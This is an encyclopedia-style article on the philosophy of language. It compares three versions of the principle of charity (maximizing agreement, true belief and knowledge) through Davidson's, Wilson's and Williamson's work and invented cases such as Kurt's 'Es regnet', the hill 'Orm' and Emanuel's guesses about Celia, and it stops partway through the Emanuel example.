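# Maximizing agreement, truth or knowledge: three versions of the principle of charity in interpretation

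## Interpretation, belief and the principle of charity

The principle of charity is a rule in the philosophy of language for working out what people mean and believe. By this rule, other things equal, the better interpretation of a person is the one on which that person does better by some standard. Philosophers disagree about the standard. Some have proposed agreement with the interpreter, others truth, and Timothy Williamson has proposed knowledge. The choice matters most when the interpreter and the person being interpreted have different information, because an interpreter who assumes that someone gets things right may credit that person with beliefs about facts that only the interpreter could have learned.

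In this debate, the subject is the person whose words and mental states need interpreting. The interpreter is whoever assigns meanings and beliefs to the subject, whether a person, an idealized figure or a machine. The content of a sentence or belief is the way it represents the world as being, and so what would make it true. An interpretation assigns contents to all of a subject's sentences or beliefs together, and gives each word the same meaning wherever it occurs.

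### Radical interpretation

People who share a language rarely notice that they are interpreting each other. To reveal the assumptions they make in doing so, the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation", imagined an interpreter with no dictionary, no bilingual helper and no prior idea of what the speaker thinks. By watching what the speaker does and what is happening nearby, this interpreter can often tell that the speaker accepts a certain sentence, an attitude Davidson called holding a sentence true. This attitude is a good starting point because, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, an interpreter can know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth the speaker takes it to express.

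Even identifying which sentences a speaker holds true takes some psychology. According to *Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas 2023), interpreters usually start by treating utterances as sincere assertions and then correct for exceptions. If the listeners laugh, the speaker may have been joking. If they react angrily and the speaker angrily repeats the words, the speaker probably meant them.

A person accepts a sentence partly because of what it means and partly because of what the person believes. Suppose a man named Kurt looks out at the rain and says "Es regnet". The words may mean that it is raining, and Kurt may believe that it is. Or they may mean that it is snowing, and Kurt may have mistaken the rain for snow. Both explanations fit what he said. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could work out the other, but the radical interpreter knows neither.

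Davidson broke into the circle by holding belief fixed. The interpreter assumes that Kurt is mostly right about his surroundings and then works out what his sentences mean. In Siantonas's version of the case, Kurt says "Es regnet" only when it is raining. On a cloudy day, some other people standing well back from a window with condensation running down it say "Es regnet" too, and Kurt, who is right beside the glass, seems to challenge them. The interpreter can now see that Kurt holds the sentence true when it is raining and not otherwise. This is a fact about when he accepts the sentence, and establishing it doesn't require crediting him with an opinion about its meaning. Assuming that he is usually right, the interpreter concludes that "Es regnet", in Kurt's language, is true if and only if it is raining.

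Once an interpreter knows what a sentence means, they can infer what a speaker who accepts it believes. If Kurt accepts the sentence that means it is raining, he believes that it is raining. The people at the back of the room also believed this, and they were wrong. The method therefore allows for mistaken beliefs, but an interpreter can recognize one only after using a larger number of correct judgments to work out what the speakers' words mean.

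Siantonas separates two reasons Davidson gave for making the assumption. The first is that if a creature had no tendency to get things right, we would have no reason to treat it as having beliefs or saying anything. The second is that even a false belief needs many true ones around it to have a definite subject matter. Someone who says "There is milk in the fridge" may be wrong about the milk. But unless they also believe that there is a fridge in the house, that fridges are cold and that milk keeps better in the cold, it is doubtful that they are talking about milk and a fridge at all.

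### Charles and Caesar

N. L. Wilson introduced the name "principle of charity" in 1959, before Davidson's paper, in "Substance without Substrata", while discussing how a name comes to refer to someone. In Wilson's example, Charles accepts five sentences, which say that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, died by murder on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a construction in Latin grammar) and married Boudica. The interpreter understands every word Charles uses except the name "Caesar", but knows no Roman history, and so searches through all the individuals in the universe for the one who fits. Nobody fits all five sentences, because one man fits the first four and someone else was married to Boudica. Wilson's rule is to pick whoever will "make the largest possible number of Charles' statements true". The interpreter therefore picks Julius Caesar, who fits four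 of the five, and concludes that Charles is wrong about the marriage.

Wilson's rule picks the interpretation that makes the largest number of a speaker's beliefs true, even if that number is less than half. Jackman (2003), in *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, gives the case of a speaker with fifteen beliefs about "Aristotle", seven of them true of a certain man and no more than six true of anyone else. By Wilson's rule the name refers to that man, although eight of the beliefs are false of him. Jackman objects to Davidson that even if his arguments show that a subject's beliefs must be mostly true, many interpretations could meet that condition, and the arguments give no reason to choose the one that makes the most beliefs true. This seems right, so a maximizing principle needs separate support, for instance from its results in particular cases.

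The American philosopher W. V. Quine took up Wilson's idea in *Word and Object* (1960), where he imagined a linguist translating a completely unknown language. The linguist should translate an expression as "not" if adding it to a sentence regularly turns the speakers' assent into dissent, and as "and" if speakers accept two sentences joined by it exactly when they accept both sentences separately. Quine thought that if a translation makes a whole people look incapable of simple logic, a bad translation is the more likely explanation.

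### A method or a constitutive principle

Wilson wanted to know how words are connected to things, and he asked how one would discover the bearer of a name as a way of asking what makes someone its bearer. He did not suppose that a real interpreter could inspect every individual in the universe. A principle of charity can address either question. As a method, it helps an interpreter find out what contents words and beliefs already have, much as a doctor's rule of thumb helps to find an illness the patient already has. As a constitutive principle, it is part of what gives a word or belief its content. Siantonas compares the second kind of inquiry to asking what makes the United Kingdom a state, which someone can sensibly ask without doubting that it is one.

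Charity has to meet a stricter standard as a constitutive principle than as a method. A method can be worth following even if it sometimes fails, but Jackman points out that when a constitutive principle assigns the wrong content, the case is a counterexample and not merely an exception. This is why so much of the literature consists of short, carefully constructed stories in which a proposed principle picks out the wrong person or thing.

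Jackman and Siantonas agree that Wilson meant a constitutive principle and that Quine, in 1960, was mainly giving the translator a method. Jackman finds something stronger in Quine's *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), where the translator builds our own logic into the translation from the start. Richard Grandy's rival "principle of humanity" tells us to interpret others as believing and wanting what we would in their position. He too was chiefly after a method, one that would help to predict behavior. Davidson's aim is disputed. Al-Khalfa, in *Fixing Reference by Maximizing Knowledge*, takes Davidson's principle to explain how sentences and beliefs get their content. Siantonas finds Davidson interested both in this and in what an interpreter could know, and on what evidence, but notes that his papers dwell mostly on the second. Davidson's texts support both readings, and the comparison of the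 three versions depends little on which is right.

There is no such doubt about David Lewis and Williamson. Lewis imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the subject as a physical system and has to work out the subject's beliefs, desires and meanings. McGlynn (2012), in *Interpretation and Knowledge Maximization*, states the resulting view. For a thought to have a certain content is for it to be true that an interpreter who knew all the facts that are not themselves about content, and who followed the correct principles, would assign it that content. The interpreter is only a device for describing how some facts determine others. Still, such an interpreter always knows vastly more than the subject does. So if charity is constitutive, subjects ordinarily lack the interpreter's evidence, and a principle that handles such subjects badly will go wrong in nearly every case.

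### Why the whole system comes at once

Whenever it rains near Kurt, drops of water are also striking the ground, so his use of "Es regnet" fits either reading. Siantonas suggests that an interpreter can start from either one and refine it later using other sentences, which show, for example, whether Kurt uses the same verb of a garden sprinkler and what he calls the ground. The interpreter therefore cannot work through the language one sentence at a time, because the meaning of each word constrains the meanings of the rest. Philosophers call this view meaning holism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) describes it as the view that the meanings of all the words in a language are interdependent.

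Charity gives the wrong results if an interpreter applies it to one word in isolation. Jackman imagines a man who walks down the street, feels water dripping on him from air conditioners and says "It is raining". Counting the drips as part of what he means by "rain" would make his remark true. But the same man would insist that rain does not come from air conditioners, and he would say "That's not rain" if he saw where the drops came from. The reading that makes his casual remark true would make false several things he believes much more firmly. Given all his beliefs, it is more charitable to conclude that he made a mistake.

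Sometimes an interpreter cannot avoid attributing some error to the subject. Suppose a subject accepts three sentences containing unfamiliar words, "All bloofs are verns", "No verns are miggles" and "Some bloofs are miggles", and the interpreter has already identified "all", "no" and "some". If bloofs are dogs, verns are mammals and miggles are reptiles, the first two sentences are true and the third is false. If bloofs are birds, verns are animals that can fly and miggles are penguins, the last two are true and the first is false. At least one sentence is false whatever the three words mean, because if the first two are true, then no bloof is a miggle and the third is false.

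The proof depends on each word keeping its meaning from one sentence to the next. If "bloofs" could mean dogs in the first sentence and snakes in the third, all three would come out true, but the interpreter could then explain away any subject's mistakes in the same way. The principle constrains interpretation only if each word has one meaning. With that requirement, the interpreter must attribute some error to every subject whose accepted sentences conflict, which includes nearly everyone, since people often fail to notice inconsistencies among their beliefs. Here, at most two of the three sentences can be true. Several interpretations achieve this, and the interpreter can choose between them only by considering the subject's other sentences.

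A subject with consistent beliefs raises the opposite worry. Al-Khalfa observes that if maximizing truth is the interpreter's only constraint, nothing prevents an interpretation on which everything the subject believes is true, even when some of it is plainly false. The principle therefore needs its "other things equal" clause, which lets other constraints limit charity, or else it needs a standard that an interpreter cannot meet so easily by reassigning meanings.

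### Knowledge and true belief

Wilson's rule counts true sentences and ignores how Charles came to accept them. Siantonas imagines that Charles memorized eight sentences about Caesar when he was young, four true and four false, and has since happened to forget three of the false ones. He still scores four out of five, but many philosophers would hesitate to say that he knows much about Caesar, because he is right by luck.

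A simpler example, also from Siantonas, shows the difference within a single belief. A woman sees rain on a screen that she takes for a window. The screen displays weather at random, but it happens to be raining outside. Her belief that it is raining is true, but she does not know that it is raining, because she could easily have looked when the screen was showing a clear day. A man walking outside in the same rain does know, because he sees and feels it and could hardly have been wrong.

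Philosophers call a belief safe if similar beliefs, formed in similar ways in nearby possible situations, would also be true. Her belief is not safe in this sense. Williamson holds that knowledge requires safety, but he denies that safety is enough for knowledge or that any list of further conditions would complete a definition. Whether a belief is safe depends partly on the subject's surroundings. Looking at the screen could feel exactly like looking through a real window, but only looking through the window would give her knowledge of the weather.

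Knowledge requires truth. Nobody knows that it is raining when it is dry, however good their reasons for thinking so. Everything a subject knows is therefore a true belief, but many true beliefs are not knowledge, so the standards of truth and knowledge can rank interpretations differently. Williamson built his case on the possibility that one interpretation gives a subject more true beliefs while another gives the same subject more knowledge.

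Agreement maximization, which Davidson started with and later adjusted, favors the interpretation on which the subject and the interpreter agree as much as possible. Truth maximization favors the interpretation on which as much as possible of what the subject believes is true, whatever the interpreter thinks. Knowledge maximization favors the interpretation on which the subject knows as much as possible.

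## Maximizing agreement and maximizing true belief

Agreement maximization and truth maximization each score an interpretation by counting sentences the subject holds true. The agreement score is the number of these sentences whose content, under that interpretation, the interpreter believes, and the truth score is the number whose content is true. Other things equal, the best interpretation is the one with the highest score.

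Philosophers already use something like the truth score to choose between theories of ordinary words. Stoutenburg, in *Principles of Interpretive Charity and the Semantics of Knowledge Attributions*, applies it to the word "know". A skeptical theory scores badly because it implies that people who say "I know I have hands" nearly always speak falsely. Contextualists hold that the standard for knowing varies with the speaker's situation. Their theory scores well because "I know I have hands" can be true in everyday conversation, and "I do not know I am not a brain in a vat" can be true in a philosophy seminar. Stoutenburg uses the percentage of claims that come out true, which ranks rival interpretations in the same order as a count if they cover the same sentences.

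The list must include only sentences the subject holds true, not everything the subject says. Stoutenburg notes that English speakers often exaggerate when they say "a million". More of their claims would be true if the phrase meant "annoyingly many", but it means 1,000,000. A man who complains that he dropped a million toothpicks doesn't hold it true that there were a million, so his complaint isn't on the list.

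The scores are a simplification. Davidson wrote in "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983, reprinted unchanged in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, 2001) that "there is no useful way to count beliefs". Small invented examples with a fixed list of sentences avoid that difficulty and are enough to show how the two standards differ.

### Where the scores differ

Suppose an island has two hills, and a visiting interpreter understands everything an islander says except the name "Orm", which must refer to one of the hills. The islander accepts four sentences, which say that Orm is the higher hill, that it has a spring, that it has a chapel and that sheep graze on it. In fact, the west hill is higher and has the only spring, the east hill has the only chapel, and sheep graze on both. The interpreter knows about the chapel and the sheep. She wrongly believes that the east hill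 is higher, and she has no opinion about springs.

| Sentence the islander accepts | If "Orm" is the east hill | If "Orm" is the west hill |
|---|---|---|
| Orm is the higher hill | Interpreter believes it; false | Interpreter rejects it; true |
| Orm has a spring near the top | Interpreter has no opinion; false | Interpreter has no opinion; true |
| Orm has a ruined chapel | Interpreter believes it; true | Interpreter rejects it; false |
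| Sheep graze on Orm | Interpreter believes it; true | Interpreter believes it; true |
| **Agreement score** | 3 | 1 |
| **Truth score** | 2 | 3 |

Maximizing agreement favors the east-hill reading, and maximizing true belief favors the west-hill reading. On the east-hill reading, the islander shares the interpreter's mistake about the heights, which counts as agreement. On the west-hill reading, she is right about both the spring and the heights, but neither belief counts as agreement, because the interpreter has never heard of the spring and is wrong about the heights.

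A short calculation gives the general rule. For any interpretation, let *m* be the number of held-true sentences whose content is false although the interpreter believes it. Let *u* be the number whose content is true although the interpreter does not believe it. Both scores include the sentences whose content is true and which the interpreter also believes, so these cancel out when we subtract one score from the other:

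agreement score − truth score = *m* − *u*

For the east hill, *m* is 1 and *u* is 0, so the agreement score is higher by one. For the west hill, *m* is 0 and *u* is 2, so it is lower by two. The scores are equal whenever *m* and *u* are equal, and in particular when the interpreter is neither mistaken nor ignorant about anything the interpretation has the subject believe. If the gap between the scores were the same for every interpretation, both standards would still lead to the same choice. The choices differ only if the gap varies enough between interpretations to change which one scores highest.

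### Why the interpreter cannot see the difference

Suppose the visitor decides to maximize truth and starts filling in the table herself. She has to rely on her own view of the hills to decide whether the east hill is higher, and she writes "true". She will do the same with everything else she believes, because to believe something is to take it to be true. She has no entry for the spring. She could guess, or award half a point, but her guess would be one more opinion of her own. She may admit that she is probably wrong about something on the island, but she still wouldn't know which entry to change.

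An interpreter trying to maximize truth will therefore proceed in the same way as one trying to maximize agreement, if they start with the same beliefs. The standards differ in what follows when an interpreter learns something new. Suppose the visitor climbs the west hill, finds the spring and sees that the east hill is lower. The agreement scores are now 2 for the east hill and 3 for the west, the same as the truth scores. If truth is the standard of correctness, she has discovered that her first choice was wrong. If agreement with the interpreter is the standard, her first choice was correct when she made it and a different choice is correct now, although nothing about the islander has changed. Under the agreement standard, two visitors with different opinions about the hills could also both be correct in assigning the name to different hills.

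Any method for finding out what people mean depends on the interpreter in this way, since interpreters have only their own beliefs to work from. But this dependence is very hard to accept in a constitutive principle, because what the islander means by "Orm" should not depend on whether a visitor has climbed a hill. A defender of agreement who wants a constitutive principle therefore has to say whose agreement counts, and the obvious choice is someone who makes no mistakes.

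Davidson imagined such an interpreter in the 1983 paper, one "omniscient about the world" and about what would cause the speaker to accept any sentence. For this interpreter *m* and *u* are always zero, so each interpretation's agreement score equals its truth score. But the interpreter's greater knowledge does not limit which beliefs the subject is credited with. Suppose there is silver deep inside the west hill, which nobody on the island can detect, and the islander also accepts "Orm is zelk". If "Orm" is the west hill and "zelk" means "contains silver", the sentence is true and the all-knowing interpreter agrees with it, so the reading earns a point on both scores. The visitor did not know about the silver, so she would have given the reading no point, and her ignorance happened to keep her from crediting the islander with a belief about silver.

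### Davidson's formulations

Davidson's early papers combine the two standards, often in one sentence. In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), in a passage that Al-Khalfa quotes, he wanted an interpretation to make speakers right when plausibly possible, "according, of course, to our own view of what is ...". A year later, in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) told the interpreter to assign sentences truth conditions that "actually obtain (in our own opinion)" just when the speaker holds those sentences true. The parenthesis turns a rule about truth into a rule about agreement. Later in the paper he spoke of optimizing agreement, and the following year he suggested that "optimize" might be better than "maximize".

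In "Thought and Talk" (1975), Davidson explained how he moved from true belief to agreement as the standard for interpretation. He argued that an interpretation cannot be right if it has a speaker accepting very many false sentences, so it counts in favor of an interpretation that sentences are true when speakers hold them true. But the speaker may be wrong, and so may the interpreter, so he concluded that general agreement between the two must count in the end. This argument explains well why an interpreter has to work with her own opinions. It doesn't support agreement as a standard of correctness, because if the interpreter may be wrong, agreement can mislead her.

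By the time of "The Method of Truth in Metaphysics" (1977), Davidson was distinguishing agreement from truth. He granted that no amount of agreement guarantees truth, and he argued separately that people can share a false belief only if much else they agree on is true. The fairest reading of his view from then on is that an interpreter can aim at agreement and, if the interpretation succeeds, can expect to find that the speaker's beliefs are generally true.

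The words "just when" in the 1974 rule exclude trivial readings that a simple count of held-true sentences would allow. Suppose an interpreter reads Kurt's "Es regnet" as "There is weather". On this reading, the sentence is true whenever Kurt accepts it, so the reading scores at least as well on a simple count as "It is raining", and better if he is ever wrong about rain. But Kurt does not accept the sentence on dry days, when there is still weather. Davidson asked for conditions that hold when the speaker accepts the sentence and fail when he does not, so his rule excludes this reading.

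Taken strictly, though, the same requirement favors the wrong reading when the subject is ignorant. If Kurt is in a windowless cellar, he may have no inclination to say "Es regnet" when it is raining. This counts against the correct reading, "It is raining", and "It is raining and Kurt can tell that it is" would fit his behavior better. A sensible interpreter would reject that second reading, because being in the cellar explains why Kurt has missed the rain. So the rule needs an exception for ignorance that the interpreter can explain. Davidson stated an exception only for error, but he also asked the interpreter to follow the rule only as far as possible and to use common sense.

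Charity's role changes over the stages of interpretation. Bennett (1985), in *Critical notice of Davidson's Inquiries into Truth and Interpretation*, quotes Davidson's order of work. The interpreter first identifies the logical words, then interprets sentences such as "It is raining here now", whose truth depends on where and when someone utters them, and finally everything else. At the first two stages it makes little difference whether she aims at agreement or truth, because she and the subject both accept the plain truths of logic, and both can see the rain if they are standing in the same field. They are likely to have different information about the distant past, the insides of hills or the causes of disease. To interpret sentences on these subjects, she has to rely on connections with sentences she has already interpreted, and it is here that the scores for agreement and truth are most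 likely to diverge.

### His reasons for charity

Davidson had two reasons for requiring charity. One, as Kurt's case showed, is that an interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker holds true cannot begin interpreting without assuming general agreement. "Charity is forced on us", Davidson wrote. He thought it meaningless to worry that adopting it might lead us into massive error, because there are no mistakes for us to make until we have matched many of the speaker's sentences with ours. In *Charity Goes Deep*, Avramides (2025) agrees with Davidson that charity is not optional, but looks to the American philosopher Stanley Cavell for a possible explanation.

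His other reason, illustrated by the milk in the fridge, is that a belief has a definite subject matter only if the person who holds it has many other beliefs. The 1977 paper put this in terms of agreement. If I am right that you have a certain belief, you must have "a pattern of beliefs much like mine" (quoted by Al-Khalfa). This follows only if my pattern is the kind that a belief about that subject requires. If I learned nearly everything I think about clouds from a bad textbook and you learned from a good one, our patterns may differ a great deal even though we both have beliefs about clouds.

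As Jackman objected, neither reason shows that agreement or true belief should be maximized. In 1974 Davidson said, more modestly, that meaningful disagreement depends on "some foundation" in agreement. A foundation can be adequate without being as large as possible, and two interpretations can both provide one while giving a disputed word different meanings.

### Whether anyone believed the earth was flat

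In "Thought and Talk", Davidson used the point about subject matter to ask how clear it is that some ancient people believed the earth was flat. The earth is one of several large, cool, solid bodies that travel around a very large, hot star. He suggested that if someone believed none of this, we may doubt that their thoughts were about the earth at all. He left the question open, saying it was enough if it shook our confidence that they held the belief.

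Historical evidence should give us confidence that many ancient people believed the earth was flat. According to Tales of Times Forgotten's *Debunking the Misconception of the Flat Earth* (2019), most people before about 500 BC seem to have pictured a flat, table-like earth with the sky as a dome above. The site attributes this picture to the Sumerians and other early Mesopotamians, the Egyptians of the pharaohs and the writers of the Hebrew Bible. A follower of Davidson could reply that historians know this only through translations, which rest on the translators' own assumptions about what the ancients believed. But those translators still found that the texts describe a flat earth, even though they were trying to make sense of them and had every reason to avoid absurd readings.

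Greek evidence is stronger, because the Greeks argued with each other about the earth's shape. In *On the Heavens*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle discussed thinkers who held that the earth was flat and shaped like a drum. They pointed out that when the sun is partly below the horizon, the line that cuts across it looks straight. Aristotle answered that the earth's shadow has a curved edge during an eclipse of the moon, and that travelers going north or south see different stars. This argument makes sense only if both sides were talking about the same thing. On the most natural reading, they were talking about the earth, and one side was wrong about its shape.

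Aristotle's beliefs raise a further difficulty for Davidson's suggestion. He knew that the earth is round, but he thought that it stayed still at the center of the universe while the sun went around it. If nobody can think about the earth without believing that it circles a star, then Aristotle was not thinking about the earth either, and so could not have known that it is round.

Davidson's general claim holds even without his example. A Sumerian farmer who knew no astronomy still believed, truly, that the earth lay under his feet, that crops grew out of it, that it was bigger than any field and that people buried their dead in it. Those beliefs seem enough to make his false belief about its shape a belief about the earth. Davidson himself wrote in 1977 that a person who thinks a cloud is crossing the sun needs some suitable set of further beliefs, but no particular ones. His flat-earth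 remark was wrong because it required the ancients to hold the beliefs that a modern interpreter would mention first. This is a small example of the danger of measuring people by agreement, since it made the interpreter's own scientific education a condition for having thoughts about the ground.

### Errors an interpreter can explain

The most familiar objection to Davidson is that he makes other people too much like the interpreter. He anticipated part of this objection in the 1974 paper, where he limited the search for agreement by considerations of simplicity, "hunches about the effects of social conditioning" and what we know, from common sense or science, about how people come to make mistakes.

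Davidson gave the example of ketches and yawls, two-masted sailing boats that differ in the position of the smaller mast at the back. A ketch sails by and your friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl". He may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, but if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, Davidson thought it more plausible that your friend uses the word "yawl" a little differently from you and has made no mistake about the mast's position.

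Considered on its own, "That is a yawl", said of a ketch, expresses a true belief that the interpreter shares if the friend uses "yawl" to mean "ketch", but not if the word has its usual meaning. Maximizing either agreement or true belief would therefore favor reinterpreting the word even if the friend were half blind and looking into the sun. Davidson's verdict depended on the friend's eyesight and line of sight, which play no part in either calculation. He was already using the friend's evidence to decide whether to attribute a mistake.

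Davidson repeated the point in 1983, noting that when a rabbit runs past, speaker and observer may form different beliefs about what they have just seen. He did not think an interpreter could deal with such differences sentence by sentence. She should make the speaker as intelligible as possible, given his actions, his words and "his place in the world", and should accept error "where it can be best explained", since she can find him right about some things only by finding him wrong about others.

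An exception for explicable error is useful only if the explanation does not just restate the error. Stoutenburg quotes the contextualist Keith DeRose, who presumes that people's natural descriptions of a situation are true unless they rest on false beliefs about the underlying facts. Stoutenburg finds it hard to make this exception precise. A woman who says "I know" when she does not know has the false belief that she knows. If that counts as a false belief about the underlying facts, the rule amounts to presuming that claims to know are true except when they are false. Davidson's examples avoid this problem because an interpreter can establish that someone has poor eyesight or a bad viewing angle without first deciding what he meant by "yawl".

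The allowance for error does not address true beliefs that an interpreter wrongly supposes to be within the subject's reach. If the all-knowing interpreter takes the islander to believe that there is silver in the hill, the belief is true, so there is no mistake to explain. Davidson asked for an explanation when a subject is wrong, but he did not state a similar demand that the interpreter be able to explain how a subject came to be right.

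Some of Davidson's other qualifications might cover the case. His 1973 formula required interpreters to make speakers right only when this was "plausibly possible", and it isn't plausible that islanders without mines or instruments know what is deep in their hill. An interpreter's hunches about social conditioning could rule out the belief for the same reason. In a footnote to the 1983 paper, he also said that an interpreter should take account of a speaker's desires from the start, because beliefs and desires together explain actions. If the islanders want silver but never dig for it, the simplest explanation is that they don't believe there is silver in the hill.

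That check works only for beliefs that would affect what someone does. If the islanders have no use for silver, they would behave the same way with or without the belief. An interpreter would then have to rely on plausibility and social conditioning to decide whether they hold it, and Davidson did not say how much these should count against a gain in truth or agreement.

### Responding to the same features of the world

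In "Three Varieties of Knowledge" (1991), Davidson divided charity into two principles. The principle of coherence leads the interpreter to look for logical consistency in the speaker's thought. The principle of correspondence leads her to assume that the speaker is reacting to the same features of the world that she would react to "under similar circumstances". Davidson still described the result as crediting the speaker with what the interpreter takes to be true belief. But the principle of correspondence starts with what the speaker is reacting to, and it does not require the interpreter to find as much agreement as possible.

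Davidson reached this rule by asking which of a belief's many causes determines its content. When Kurt sees rain, the causes of his belief include the clouds that formed over the sea the day before, the falling drops and the light entering his eyes. All of these are present every time, so listing them cannot settle which one the belief is about. Davidson answered that the belief is about the cause two people share. Kurt and the interpreter both react to the falling drops, and each can see the other reacting to them. Davidson called this triangulation, because the content lies where the lines from two observers meet.

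Triangulation limits what an interpreter can attribute to a subject, because a fact that only the interpreter reacts to is not a shared cause. If she can read the boat's name only through binoculars, and her friend has none, she has no reason to suppose that her friend is responding to the name too. To work out what she would respond to in her friend's circumstances, she has to ask what she would notice without the binoculars.

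The interpreter can also explain why a subject's simple perceptual beliefs are true. In his introduction to the 2001 collection, Davidson wrote that someone perceives that it is snowing when falling snow causes them, through the senses and in the right way, to believe that it is snowing. If an interpreter takes Kurt to believe that it is snowing because he is looking at snow, she can explain how he came to be right. The charge that Davidson credits subjects with too much therefore has little force for beliefs of this kind.

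The rule is less clear when the interpreter's advantage comes from what she has learned rather than what she can see. Suppose a doctor and a patient look at the same X-ray, and the patient makes a remark in a language the doctor is only beginning to understand. It might mean "There is a fracture" or "There is a dark line". If the doctor stood where the patient is standing, with the patient's eyesight, she would still notice the fracture, because she has learned to recognize fractures. If she keeps this training when she imagines herself in similar circumstances, the rule supports crediting the patient with a diagnosis.

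She can avoid that by counting what the patient has learned as part of the patient's circumstances. But then she is asking how someone with the patient's education would respond to the picture, no longer how she would respond herself. Grandy's principle of humanity explicitly makes this change, while Davidson's wording only permits it. Further observation may also help. If the patient makes the same remark about a scratch on the film, the doctor can give up the diagnosis. But she has to come across such a case, and for some words there may never be one.

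Davidson conceded in 1983 that his method applies directly, at best, to sentences that people accept or reject as their surroundings change. An interpreter has to work out the meaning of other sentences from their connections to these. The further a sentence is from anything two people can look at together, the less triangulation restricts its content, and the more the interpreter depends on a general preference for making the speaker right. "Orm is zelk" is far from anything observable in this way if it never leads the islander to do anything others can observe. On the silver reading it would be true, and an all-knowing interpreter would agree with it. Under Davidson's stated rules, the interpreter doesn't have to explain how the islander could have found out that it was true.

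## Williamson's proposal to maximize knowledge

The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson has proposed a principle of charity that says the best interpretation, other things equal, is the one on which the subject knows the most. This principle takes account of how the subject could have found something out. If "Orm is zelk" means that the west hill contains silver, the islander has a true belief but not knowledge, because she has no way of detecting silver inside a hill. Her belief therefore doesn't count in favor of that interpretation under Williamson's principle.

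A knowledge score works much like the truth score. For each interpretation, we count the sentences the subject holds true whose content, on that interpretation, the subject knows. Since people can know only truths, this score is never higher than the truth score. Let *l* be the number of held-true sentences whose content is true although the subject does not know it, often because the subject is right by luck. Then:

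truth score − knowledge score = *l*

The two standards can lead to different choices only if *l* varies between interpretations, that is, if the subject has more of these lucky truths on some interpretations than on others. To work out *l*, an interpreter has to consider how the subject came to accept each sentence, and whether someone who formed beliefs in that way could easily have been wrong. The interpreter doesn't need to consider this to work out the agreement and truth scores.

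According to McGlynn, the principle covers silent judgments as well as speech. McGlynn also says that Williamson, unlike Lewis, does not hope to explain content entirely in terms of facts that don't involve content, so Williamson can use knowledge in stating the principle even though knowledge is a state with content.

### From assertion to interpretation

Williamson (1996) first made the proposal in a footnote to "Knowing and Asserting", an article arguing that one should assert something only if one knows it. Suppose expert mathematicians, as a practical joke, tell you falsely that someone has proved a theorem. You may reasonably think you are entitled to assert the theorem, but on Williamson's account you are not, because the experts had no knowledge to pass on to you.

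In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, Williamson (2002, first published 2000) connected this rule with Lewis's question about what makes a language the language of a particular community. A language, in this sense, pairs sentences with what they express. There are endlessly many such pairings, including one in which "It is raining" means that grass is blue. Lewis answered that a community has a convention of truthfulness in one of these languages, so its members try never to utter sentences that are false in it. Williamson suggested instead a convention of knowledgeableness, under which people in normal contexts should utter a sentence only if they know that what it expresses is true. He concluded that charity should give "high marks to interpretations on which speakers tend to assert what they know", and he preferred this standard to truth or reasonable belief.

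Williamson never spelled the argument out, as McGlynn complains, but it might go like this. Suppose some villagers' remarks about rain fit two languages equally well. In the first, the remarks are about rain in the village. In the second, they are about rain in a distant valley that nobody from the village has visited, where by coincidence it always rains at the same times. If the villagers have a convention of speaking from knowledge, they can't be speaking the second language, because they would break the convention almost every time they mentioned rain.

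This is a good reason not to settle for truth alone. But Lewis's convention would exclude the second language too, since he took being truthful to involve avoiding sentences one doesn't believe, and the villagers have no beliefs about the valley. So the example doesn't rule out maximizing true belief rather than knowledge. Williamson was also tentative about the convention, saying only that it "might" be part of what makes a language the language of a community. A convention of speech doesn't apply to thoughts that people keep to themselves, so he needed a claim about belief to extend the principle to those thoughts.

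### Belief and knowledge

In the introduction to the same book, Williamson wrote that "belief aspires to knowledge". Most philosophers then tried to explain knowledge as true belief plus something else, and they had spent decades looking for the extra element. Williamson doubted that there was one. Everything red is colored, but nobody can define red as "colored" plus some further feature that we can describe without mentioning red. Similarly, everyone who knows something may believe it, even though knowledge is not belief plus separate features. Williamson raised the possibility of explaining belief through knowledge instead, so that believing something is being in a state sufficiently like knowing it, as far as one can tell from the inside.

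Williamson compared knowledge with action. If someone shouts "Don't move!" and you try to move but are paralyzed, you stay still, but in one sense you have not obeyed, because staying still was not your doing. You matched the command by accident, much as a lucky guess matches the facts. Philosophers of action would not equate such accidents with intentional actions, and Williamson thought that philosophers of mind should not equate lucky true belief with knowledge.

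The comparison makes knowledge an attractive standard for belief, though a philosopher who thinks that beliefs aim only at truth can accept everything in the example about the command. In *Where Did It Come From?*, which looks back on the book, Williamson (2022) added psychological evidence that people and other primates recognize knowledge more readily than true belief. In one experiment, Horschler, Santos and MacLean let rhesus monkeys watch a person who saw a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes. Then, while something blocked the person's view, either the fruit moved out of its box and straight back in, or the box opened and closed with the fruit still inside. The monkeys looked longer when the person reached into the wrong box, which suggests surprise, but only if the fruit had stayed where it was.

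In both conditions the person would still have had a true belief about where the fruit was, so Williamson takes the monkeys to be tracking what the person knows. The experimenters spoke more cautiously of an "awareness relation". Either way, the monkeys seem to attend to how someone is connected with a fact, and not only to whether that person would be right about it. This is evidence about how interpreters proceed, but it does not show that knowledge helps to determine what anyone's beliefs are about, since the monkeys' method may simply be convenient.

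### Emanuel and Celia

In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement*, Williamson (2004) wanted to explain why beliefs tend to be true, and no longer argued mainly from assertion. He rejected Davidson's principle as an explanation. A case in the last chapter of *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007) illustrates his objection to maximizing truth.

Emanuel is confident that he can read people's characters and histories in their faces. He looks at a stranger, Celia, who is standing in front of him, and ascribes a detailed life story to her. None of it is true of Celia, but by coincidence all of it is true of Elsie, a woman Emanuel has never seen or heard of. When he thinks "She is standing in front of me" and then goes through the life story, again using "she", which woman is he thinking about?

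Suppose he accepts eight sentences, two about what he can see and six about the life he imagines.

| Sentences Emanuel accepts | If "she" is Celia | If "she" is Elsie |
|---|---|---|
| "She is standing in front of me", "She is wearing a green coat" | Both true; he knows both | Both false |
| Six guesses, such as "She grew up on a farm" | All false | All true; he knows none of them |
| **Truth score** | 2 | 6 |
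| **Knowledge score** | 2 | 0 |
| ***l*** | 0 | 6 |

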